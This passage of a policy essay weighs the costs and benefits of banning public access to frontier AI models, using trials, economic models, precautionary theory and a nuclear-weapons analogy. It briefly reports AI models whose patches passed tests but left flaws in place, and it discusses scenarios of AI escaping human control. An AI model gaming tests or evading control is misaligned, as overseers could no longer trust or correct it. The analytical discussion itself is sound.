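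*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where about half the clinicians had AI advice built into their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the result was also compatible with no benefit.

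The AI did improve the clinicians' notes and treatment plans. It may not have done more partly because clinicians often ignored it. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the most serious alerts and rated over 90% as mostly or definitely safe, yet clinicians had fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of cases. Clinicians also sometimes accepted harmful advice. A review of 1,469 earlier records from Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found harmful AI suggestions in 7.8% of visits, and more than half of these ended up in the final notes. In 8.0% of visits, the AI fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes.

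The gap between 83% and 36% doesn't measure how many patients a ban would harm. But we can't assume it would harm none, because newer models are better than the ones in the Kenyan trial and clinicians may learn to use them. Microsoft plans to test its system next in an emergency department's waiting room. Exempting hospitals from the ban would avoid much of the medical harm, but it wouldn't help people who ask a chatbot about a symptom because they have no doctor to ask.

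### Finding flaws and fixing them

A ban can also take a model away from defenders, such as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 entries in the ledger, with only 217 labeled "fixed" and another 1,654 that were duplicates. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

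Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that some of these critics misread the ledger, which omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The 217 fixes therefore understate what the programme has achieved, though the 37,966 findings overstate it because most are unconfirmed. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of over 29,000 candidates, of which people had been able to review about 6,000.

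AI is not yet much help with the slow part, repairing software flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two frontier models on repairing six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

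A short ban would weaken the defense of open-source software less than the number of findings suggests. If Anthropic had lost the use of its model for those two months in autumn, maintainers would still have had thousands of reports to work through. A company with its own security engineers would lose more, because it can repair a flaw soon after finding it. The loss would be greater still if attackers had a comparable model, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to review it. Exempting defenders from the ban would keep most of the benefit, and paying for more maintainers might do as much good as giving them a better model.

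### Who would still have the system

A developer that could no longer sell access to its model could still use it to write software or design drugs and sell the results, while its former customers would have to compete without it. A government that exempted its own agencies could use the model to search its citizens' records or write propaganda, while journalists and opposition parties had only older models. The gap between those with access and those without would widen the longer the ban lasted.

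Exemptions would also give power to the agency that grants them. By deciding which companies and hospitals may use the model, the agency would give those it chose a commercial advantage. Applicants would therefore have a reason to lobby the agency and to keep quiet about its mistakes.

A ban would hurt ordinary users most where their alternatives to AI are worst. A rich person who can't ask a chatbot about a contract can ask a lawyer instead. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value Americans placed on AI rose only weakly with income and had no clear relationship with a college education, so a ban wouldn't necessarily inconvenience mainly professionals.

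The opposing view is that wide access spreads danger as well as power. Whether it protects people depends on what the AI can do. If a tax office uses AI to challenge people's returns, a taxpayer with the same AI can check its reasoning, so wide access makes the two sides more equal. But being able to design a pathogen does not protect anyone from others who can do the same. As with leaks from vetted organisations, each extra holder adds to the risk.

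Concentration of power is therefore a strong objection to banning a general assistant but a weak one to restricting a narrow, dangerous ability. Frontier models are a difficult case because they are general assistants that also have dangerous abilities. If a government can't restrict those abilities separately and has to ban the whole model, it can still limit the concentration of power, for instance by restricting how the developer uses the model internally and giving independent researchers access. Some of these limits would have the further drawback of slowing the developer's own safety work.

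### Information, speech and surveillance

More than 80% of the users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues use AI to look for information, over half use it to write, and about a fifth use it for self-expression. A ban therefore affects activities that constitutions protect. The European Convention on Human Rights covers the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. How far this reasoning extends to chatbots is unsettled, but it would apply more easily to a ban on all of them than to the withdrawal of one.

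A supporter of a ban can reply that people would remain free to read, write and publish whatever they could before, just as states restrict explosives without banning chemistry books. The comparison works well for an AI agent that carries out cyberattacks, but less well for a model whose only dangerous output is an explanation, because banning that model is closer to banning a book.

Enforcing a ban may restrict liberty more than the ban itself does, depending on how people get the system. Switching off a hosted model may even reduce surveillance, because the developer would have no conversations left to scan for misuse. If people have downloaded the model's weights, strict enforcement means searching their private computers.

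Suppose a country has 100 million computers, one in 1,000 holds a banned model, and the police have software that detects 99% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining computers. A search would find 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. It would also flag 999,000 computers that had none, so about ten of every eleven suspects would be innocent. If the government decides not to search, many people will keep their copies, and it can't claim the safety benefits of strict enforcement when it argues for the ban.

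### Losses that end with the ban and losses that don't

Some costs stop when access returns. A three-month ban on a product worth $124.50 a month to the average user would cost that user about $370. The economy can also recover postponed growth, but this takes longer. Furman expects annual productivity growth of around 2.5% instead of 1.5%. Suppose AI accounts for the whole extra point for ten years, and all of it depends on public use. A two-year ban at the start would leave output about 2% lower for most of the decade, after which the economy would catch up. The total loss would be about 20% of one year's output, the same as losing the full 10% gain for two years.

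In an economy of $30 trillion, that is $6 trillion, far more than the benefits anyone has measured so far. The figure depends on a forecast that could easily be wrong, so the cost of a long ban on all public AI is much harder to estimate than the cost of withdrawing one model for a month. The loss would be smaller if models improved during the ban and businesses could therefore adopt AI faster afterward.

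Other losses are permanent even if the ban is short. Ending the ban does not help a patient who died because a better diagnosis came a year late, or a company that closed while its foreign competitors kept their tools. An estimate of a ban's harms should list these losses separately, because an end date limits how many occur but does not undo them. The state's ability to enforce the ban would also outlast it. An agency that has learned to search private computers for one kind of file will still know how after the ban expires, so a law with an end date should also require the government to shut down the search system.

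## Weighing risk against cost under uncertainty

The argument for a ban depends on its third premise, that the state should deny the public a system that poses a serious risk when no adequate mitigation exists. People accept this premise for different reasons. Some expect the system to do more harm than a ban would, while others want to wait for better evidence. Some refuse to risk a catastrophe, however unlikely, and some object that bystanders never agreed to the risk. These reasons support different bans, so policymakers should know which reason they are relying on.

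### Expected value

The usual way to compare uncertain outcomes is to multiply each one by its probability. On this approach, a ban pays when

e × p × L > C + R

Here p is the probability that the harm would happen without a ban during the period the ban would cover, L is the loss if it happens, and e is the share of the risk that the ban removes. Two terms count against the ban. C is the value of the benefits the public gives up, and R is any harm the ban itself causes, such as an attack through a flaw that defenders would have found with the model's help.

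Suppose p is 0.5%, L is $20 trillion, C is $60 billion and R is zero. The expected loss without a ban is $100 billion, so a ban is worth its cost only if it removes more than 60% of the risk. These figures are illustrative but realistic in scale. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values an American life at about $10 million, a typical figure among economists, so $20 trillion is equivalent to two million deaths. American users would lose almost $60 billion from four months without any chatbots, based on the survey estimate of $172 billion a year.

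A policymaker can use this result without an exact value for e. A ban could plausibly remove more than 60% of the risk while no free model has the same dangerous ability, but not once an open-weight model does. Harm from the ban, R, quickly increases the share of risk it must remove. If R is $20 billion, the ban must remove 80% of the risk, and if R is more than $40 billion, no ban can be worth its cost.

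The result is even more sensitive to p. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $20 billion, so even a perfect ban costs more than it saves. At 5%, a ban needs to remove just over 6% of the risk to save more than it costs. Nobody can currently say which figure is closer to the truth for a frontier model.

The standard response is to average the estimates. If half the experts a government trusts put the risk at 0.01% and half put it at 1%, the average is about 0.5%, and a ban that removes 80% of the risk has an expected net benefit of about $20 billion. But the ban costs $60 billion, and it prevents less than $2 billion of expected harm if the optimists are right, while its expected net benefit is $100 billion if the pessimists are right. Finding out who is right before deciding would be worth nearly $30 billion.

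The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a common objection to such calculations. Critics say that people who calculate with made-up probabilities act as if they were in a casino, where everyone knows the odds, and that this gives them an illusion of control. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this mistake the "tuxedo fallacy".

The formula also works badly when L is enormous, because the result then depends on guesses about tiny probabilities. At $10 million a life, the extinction of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so a $60 billion ban would be worth its cost if it removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. But a critic could claim just as confidently that the ban has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, perhaps by delaying a vaccine, and the two guesses would cancel out. Expected value is therefore a better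 guide to fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where records of past losses make the estimates less speculative, than to unprecedented harms.

### What waiting is worth

A ban by itself lowers risk only while it lasts. If the same model returns with the same safeguards, the risk returns too. A moratorium can do more if people learn something useful during it.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when one option is irreversible and better information may arrive later. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The standard example is a rainforest, which a country can leave standing now and still cut down next year, but can't restore once it's cleared.

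Suppose an AI system is 90% likely to be safe, and that deploying it brings a gain of 20 if it is safe and an irreversible loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Suppose also that waiting delays any gain or loss that follows, which makes it count for 10% less.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +18 | 0 | 16.2 |
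| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | +18 | −90 | 7.2 |

Deploying the system now looks acceptable on average, but waiting to learn whether it is safe would be worth twice as much, because the state could then keep a dangerous system off the market. Waiting without learning anything is worse than deploying now, because the state takes the same risk later. A permanent ban would be worse still, with a value of zero.

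A moratorium is therefore worthwhile only if it might teach us something, but in this example a 9% chance of learning the truth is enough. If the truth is certain to emerge, waiting is better than deploying now even if it takes seven years and each year reduces the value of deployment by another 10%. But a government that can't say what it expects to learn, or what result would change its mind, should assume that its moratorium is worth 7.2.

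The example also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to limit the loss to 10, deploying now would be worth 17, slightly more than waiting to find out whether the system is dangerous. Such a withdrawal is often realistic for a hosted model that gives bad advice, but not for published weights or a model that has already helped someone start a pandemic. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a better diagnosis would have saved, and the example leaves these out.

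A ban on public AI use leaves time for researchers to improve their tests, but it cuts off the knowledge that comes only from use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning mathematically. In the model, nobody can reverse the spread of the technology, and the developer knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about the harm, or more about the gains, than society does.

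In one model of technology regulation, the regulator provably gets the best worst-case outcome from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may spread by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The cap works whatever the developer privately knows or wants, and the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway. The result supports a complete ban only while the evidence supports a cap of zero. At other times it supports a staged release, with the regulator setting the stages. Since use can only grow in the model, the result doesn't apply to withdrawing a product already on sale.

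Time is also valuable if someone uses it to make the system safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. At full speed, the company spends half its computing power on stronger models and only 5% on safety, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of the AI, is 75%. If the company instead puts all its computing power into safety research first, then follows the original development schedule from a later start, the chance falls to 8%. Customers get no service for two years and lose 13% of the service's value over five years.

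The alternative's downside is small because computing power keeps growing. A company that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, 7.5 months of it at the start would keep the monthly risk under a set ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. If it is less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet both limits. Nobody has measured this productivity, and the scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

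A ban on public use would free the 45% of computing power that served customers in Gan's scenario. The ban could reduce the risk considerably if the company spent that computing power on safety research, but it could make things worse if the company spent it on building the next model. A moratorium meant to buy time for safety should therefore set rules for how the developer must use the computing power it frees.

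### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody has reliable numbers for weighing risk against cost. Its supporters point to substances such as asbestos, which people kept using because there was no scientific proof of harm, often until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not put off "cost-effective measures" merely because the science is uncertain. By that standard, governments can't reject a ban merely because nobody has yet proved that a chatbot can help cause a pandemic. But the principle doesn't show that a ban is the right response, and the "cost-effective" condition favours milder measures that work as well.

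Strong forms of the precautionary principle go further and require action. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, such a rule is close to premise 3, since a developer that couldn't show its safeguards were adequate would have to keep its model from the public.

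Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. He means a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. A public model might help someone make a pathogen, so the rule forbids allowing it. But banning the model might deprive a vaccine researcher of help during an outbreak, so the rule forbids the ban too.

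Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes a rule this broad. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. One supposed excess was a warning label on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Harmful delays were common and serious.

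This history is evidence against the claim that precaution usually goes too far, but it is weaker evidence for banning a frontier model. The precautions Steel reviewed were mostly cheap and easy to reverse. A ban on all chatbots would cost Americans more than $14 billion a month, so governments have less room for error than they did with a warning label.

Steel also offers a way to avoid Sunstein's contradiction. A precautionary rule has three parts: the harm that triggers it, how much evidence of that harm is needed, and the action to take. For the parts to fit together, the rule must not forbid the action it calls for (consistency), and the government must choose the least costly action that passes this test (efficiency).

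The rule "if a model could possibly contribute to a million deaths, ban it" is inconsistent because a ban could also possibly contribute to a million deaths, so the same reasoning would rule out the ban. Steel proposes raising the standard of evidence just enough to remove this contradiction. The rule might require test results showing that the model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. The revised rule is consistent if there is no comparable evidence that a ban would cause mass deaths. It must also be efficient, so if limiting the model to vetted users would meet the same safety target with fewer downsides, the rule supports that instead of a ban.

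Premise 3 is defensible in this form, but it is now narrower. It applies only to a specific, severe harm supported by credible evidence, and only after the government has ruled out less burdensome measures. Sunstein says that weak forms of precaution are trivial because everyone already accepts them. Steel's version also avoids this objection, since a government that followed it couldn't delay a decision merely because the probabilities were unknown.

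### Avoiding the worst case

Some philosophers express precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example with payoffs of +20 and −100, the worst outcome of a permanent ban is zero, so someone following maximin would choose the ban over deploying now, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

This makes maximin a poor general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a likely gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. *Maximin*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that the rule would usually make people worse off, though it is attractive under certain conditions.

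A related rule, minimax regret, gives some weight to lost benefits. Under this rule, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Deploying a dangerous system means a regret of 100, while banning a safe one means a regret of 20, so minimax regret also favours the ban. If the safe system were worth more than 100, minimax regret would favour deployment, but maximin would still favour the ban however valuable the system was.

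The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. AI meets them to different degrees.

Gardiner's maximin rule applies when the probabilities are unknown or extremely unreliable, which is a fair description of the risk that an AI model will contribute to a pandemic or escape human control. Investigators can estimate the probability of fraud or bad medical advice by counting cases, so maximin is the wrong rule for those risks.

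The threat must also be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, writes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree on this. Some AI threats are clearly realistic, since developers have been unable to rule out that their models could help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Whether human extinction is a realistic threat is more controversial. If it is, the case for precaution is much stronger, but a ban on public use would do little about a model that escapes from its developer.

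Another condition for using maximin is that the options it rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes, while the option it selects guarantees an acceptable one. Allowing public use of a model that could help cause a pandemic has an unacceptable worst case. But a ban guarantees an acceptable outcome only if it prevents that pandemic. If an open-weight model can give the same help, the worst case under a ban is the same pandemic. Maximin compares only worst cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the ban. An expected-value calculation would still count the lower probability of a pandemic as a benefit of the ban.

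The hardest condition for supporters of a broad ban to meet is that people care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. The survey of American users found a sizeable minority who care a great deal about AI's benefits. A patient who might get a life-saving diagnosis has even more to gain. But if the state withdraws only the newest model and leaves slightly weaker ones on sale, most people lose little, and the condition is much easier to meet.

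Gardiner's rule therefore supports withholding a new model that poses a grave and specific danger if no one has yet published an equivalent, but it gives little support to a ban on all public AI. Other philosophers reject the rule altogether. For example, *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

### Growth, longer lives and disaster

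Economists have modeled the same choice, attaching numbers to the benefits as well as the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

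They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it then can't switch back, and the damage in each one is between one and five times what it produces. Adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The technology that raises growth more should spread more slowly because its greater power also makes a disaster worse.

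These results depend on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however few industries use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, delay also postpones the discovery, a case Acemoglu and Lensman leave to future work. Learning is also very slow in their example. By their equation, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated 20% risk only to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to 8%. People would learn almost nothing from a short moratorium spent waiting for bad news, so it would need to include active testing to justify delaying the technology's benefits.

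Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a technology too quickly when they don't pay for all the harm they cause. A government can always improve on this by temporarily banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most damage and leaving the others free to use it. This supports bans on particular uses more than a ban on a whole model. They add that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse, so the case for delay weakens as safeguards improve.

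Jones considers the greater danger that AI might kill everyone. In the simpler of two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the US is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, and people should stop using it at once.

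As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How long they should use the AI depends on how quickly this happens. If the value of an extra dollar falls slowly, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls somewhat faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

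In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Someone who opposes a ban because of AI's benefits should therefore rely on medicine rather than economic growth, at least if the danger is extinction. So far, the evidence shows medical gains far smaller than a halving of the death rate.

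Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include this option, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from living, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

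The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts far more risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years of life on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching now raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

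People can also wait for safety to improve. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk by more than roughly 2.5 percentage points, the average person's chance of dying that year anyway. By Bostrom's formula, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about three years, after which the launch would still have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once.

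In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The 97% figure counts only the lifespans of people now alive, not those of future generations. Bostrom appears to have written in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". The figure also depends on 1,400 years of life being worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom tests versions in which later years count for less, and these lead to longer delays, though usually not dramatically longer.

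Bostrom's paper mostly argues against stopping development, but it gives some support to a short ban on public use. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely. The length of the pause should depend on test results, ending sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

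However, Bostrom thinks the leading developer could run such a pause more safely than a government, because the developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government's pause could last too long or become permanent. That risk is a stronger reason to write an end date into a ban than to leave the decision to the developer, which earns nothing from the model until the pause ends.

### Risks that people never accepted

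Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would lengthen their life on average, but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy. If the old and sick got the early launch they wanted, they would be imposing a risk on everyone else.

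The same problem applies to less extreme harms. Hansson criticises cost-benefit analysis for adding up gains and losses regardless of who bears them or whether people took the risk willingly. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice has accepted some risk of a wrong answer, but a pandemic started with a chatbot's help could kill people who have never used one.

The harm principle is roughly that the state may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. It therefore supports a ban that protects bystanders much more strongly than one that protects adult users from their own choices. Defenders of precaution extend the principle to harms whose probability is unknown, provided that the harms are severe and scientifically plausible.

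Some philosophers would disregard the odds. Writing about climate change, Simon Caney argues that we must avoid policies that could plausibly lead to grave human rights violations, however unlikely those violations are, if we can do so without giving up our own rights. Caney adds that the people who take the gamble get nearly all the benefits, while others bear the danger. This is less true of AI, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for free, but it does apply to people who have no access to a model and would still be exposed to a pandemic.

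A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be impossible to follow. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, so under such a rule one objector could stop all traffic. So the size of the risk to each person has to matter. In the expected-value example, a 0.5% chance of two million deaths in a world of 8 billion people gives each person about a one-in-800,000 chance of dying, which is much lower than the yearly risk of dying on the road. A 0.5% chance of extinction would give each person a one-in-200 chance of dying, and no society lets drivers impose a risk that high on pedestrians.

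A ban also affects people without their consent, including patients who lose access to a useful tool. Governments may have a stronger duty not to harm their people than to benefit them, but it isn't obvious whether that duty favours a ban. A government that allows a dangerous model doesn't itself carry out the attacks others use it for, while one that bans a diagnostic tool directly takes something away from the sick.

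Billions of people can't each give consent, so the best available substitute is a fair procedure. The Wingspread statement calls for one that is open, informed and democratic, and that includes the people who might be affected. A developer that decides privately how much risk is acceptable doesn't meet this standard, even if its calculation is correct. An elected legislature comes much closer, whether it bans or allows the model. But it represents only its own citizens, and a pandemic or a loss of control over AI would also kill people in countries that had no vote.

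## The comparison with nuclear weapons

The argument for a ban relies on the precedent that society already keeps nuclear weapons from the public. That restriction is only one part of how governments treat nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and companies in many more run reactors under licence. Anyone who cites the precedent has to say which of these rules AI policy should copy.

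### Private bombs and private reactors

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to build, acquire or possess an atomic weapon without the government's authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. An AI bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar has similar penalties.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. In 1954 Congress let companies build and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. Some states have since restricted reactors (California has a moratorium on new ones), but federal law still licenses private power stations while forbidding private nuclear weapons.

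The public loses almost nothing from the ban on private nuclear weapons, because nobody has a legitimate private use for a nuclear bomb. The ban is also easy to enforce, since a bomb requires fissile material and the government controls who gets it. The precedent applies directly to an AI system only if banning its public use would also take almost nothing from the public and be easy to enforce.

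### Limits on governments

The most ambitious proposal for international control came first and failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, asked the United Nations to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. No country could veto punishments, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

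By November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing while they negotiated a test ban. There were no inspections, so the moratorium depended on each government's word. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history, and the United States resumed two weeks later. This is good evidence for the fear that a pause can end in a sudden leap, because a government can prepare new tests during a moratorium.

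The same three governments got further with a narrower rule, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish small ones from earthquakes. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers conducted more tests after it than before.

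Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to get them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built bombs, while North Korea joined and later left. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The treaty helped to keep the number low, as did alliances and the expense of a weapons programme.

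The superpowers limited their own arsenals in stages. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, capped missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required both sides to retire thousands of warheads and admit inspectors to their missile bases. New START, the last treaty in this series, expired in February 2026.

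Broader prohibitions have had less success. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would also forbid underground tests, but it has never come into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, only North Korea tested a bomb in the 25 years after 1998. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017, forbids possession, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

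So governments restricted nuclear weapons without abolishing them, and they did best with limits that each side could check.

### Harm, value and the line between them

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they found the analogy "informative and incomplete". They considered the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, but those of AI uncertain and changing.

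AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the case for copying a prohibition. A nuclear bomb destroys a city by itself, so possession is enough to justify alarm. An AI model usually does its worst harm by helping a person who also needs materials, skill and luck, and other defences may stop that person. Chatham House argued in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. The evidence on AI has grown since then. OpenAI, for instance, found that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, but that is far from evidence of human extinction. If the highest estimates of AI's danger are right, however, the comparison understates the case for a ban, since even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

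AI's civilian value is a stronger reason not to copy the ban on private bombs. Nuclear power also has civilian value, but governments can separate it from weapons because power stations mostly use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs use about 90%. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that no similar threshold separates civilian from military AI.

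Without a clear line between useful and dangerous uses, a complete ban on an AI model sacrifices more because it blocks both. A licence is also harder to write. A nuclear regulator can specify an enrichment level, but an AI regulator has to judge whether filters and vetted access separate the uses well enough. Some developers try to separate them themselves, as Anthropic does by selling one model in a guarded and an unguarded version.

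### Chips, copies and traces

A government needs to control only a few materials to keep people from making nuclear bombs. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda writes that a significant quantity of computing power is much harder to define. The danger of an AI system also depends on its data, design and training methods, which improve over time, while the physics of plutonium stays the same.

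AI does have one scarce input, the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier models. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips still aren't equivalent to plutonium, because smugglers have already taken many to China, other countries will eventually make their own, and better software reduces how many a developer needs.

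These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls can last, but they don't show that the controls are useless now. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States and gets most of what it uses from smuggled or remotely rented chips. The scarcity of chips therefore helps agreements on training, at least for some years. It helps a ban on use much less, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

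The comparison fails most badly on copying, because a thief can take a model's weights while leaving the original in place and then make a thousand more copies, whereas a stolen bomb is a single weapon that its owner notices is missing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. This makes a ban on possession almost unworkable unless it takes effect before the weights are published.

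Nuclear activity also leaves traces. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from radioactive particles in the air, and inspectors can find tiny amounts of enriched uranium by swabbing surfaces. Training a large model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Secret AI development is therefore harder to rule out than a secret bomb test, which makes limits agreed between rivals less reliable.

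Public use is an exception that neither side of this debate discusses much. A company that sells a model to millions of people can't keep the sale secret. If China and the United States agreed to keep models with a certain ability from their publics, each could check the other's compliance largely by opening accounts and looking for downloadable models, without needing to enter a military data centre. Inspectors might miss private sales to a few customers, and they would have to test how reliably a service refuses requests for the restricted ability.

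### Companies, countries and the missing Hiroshima

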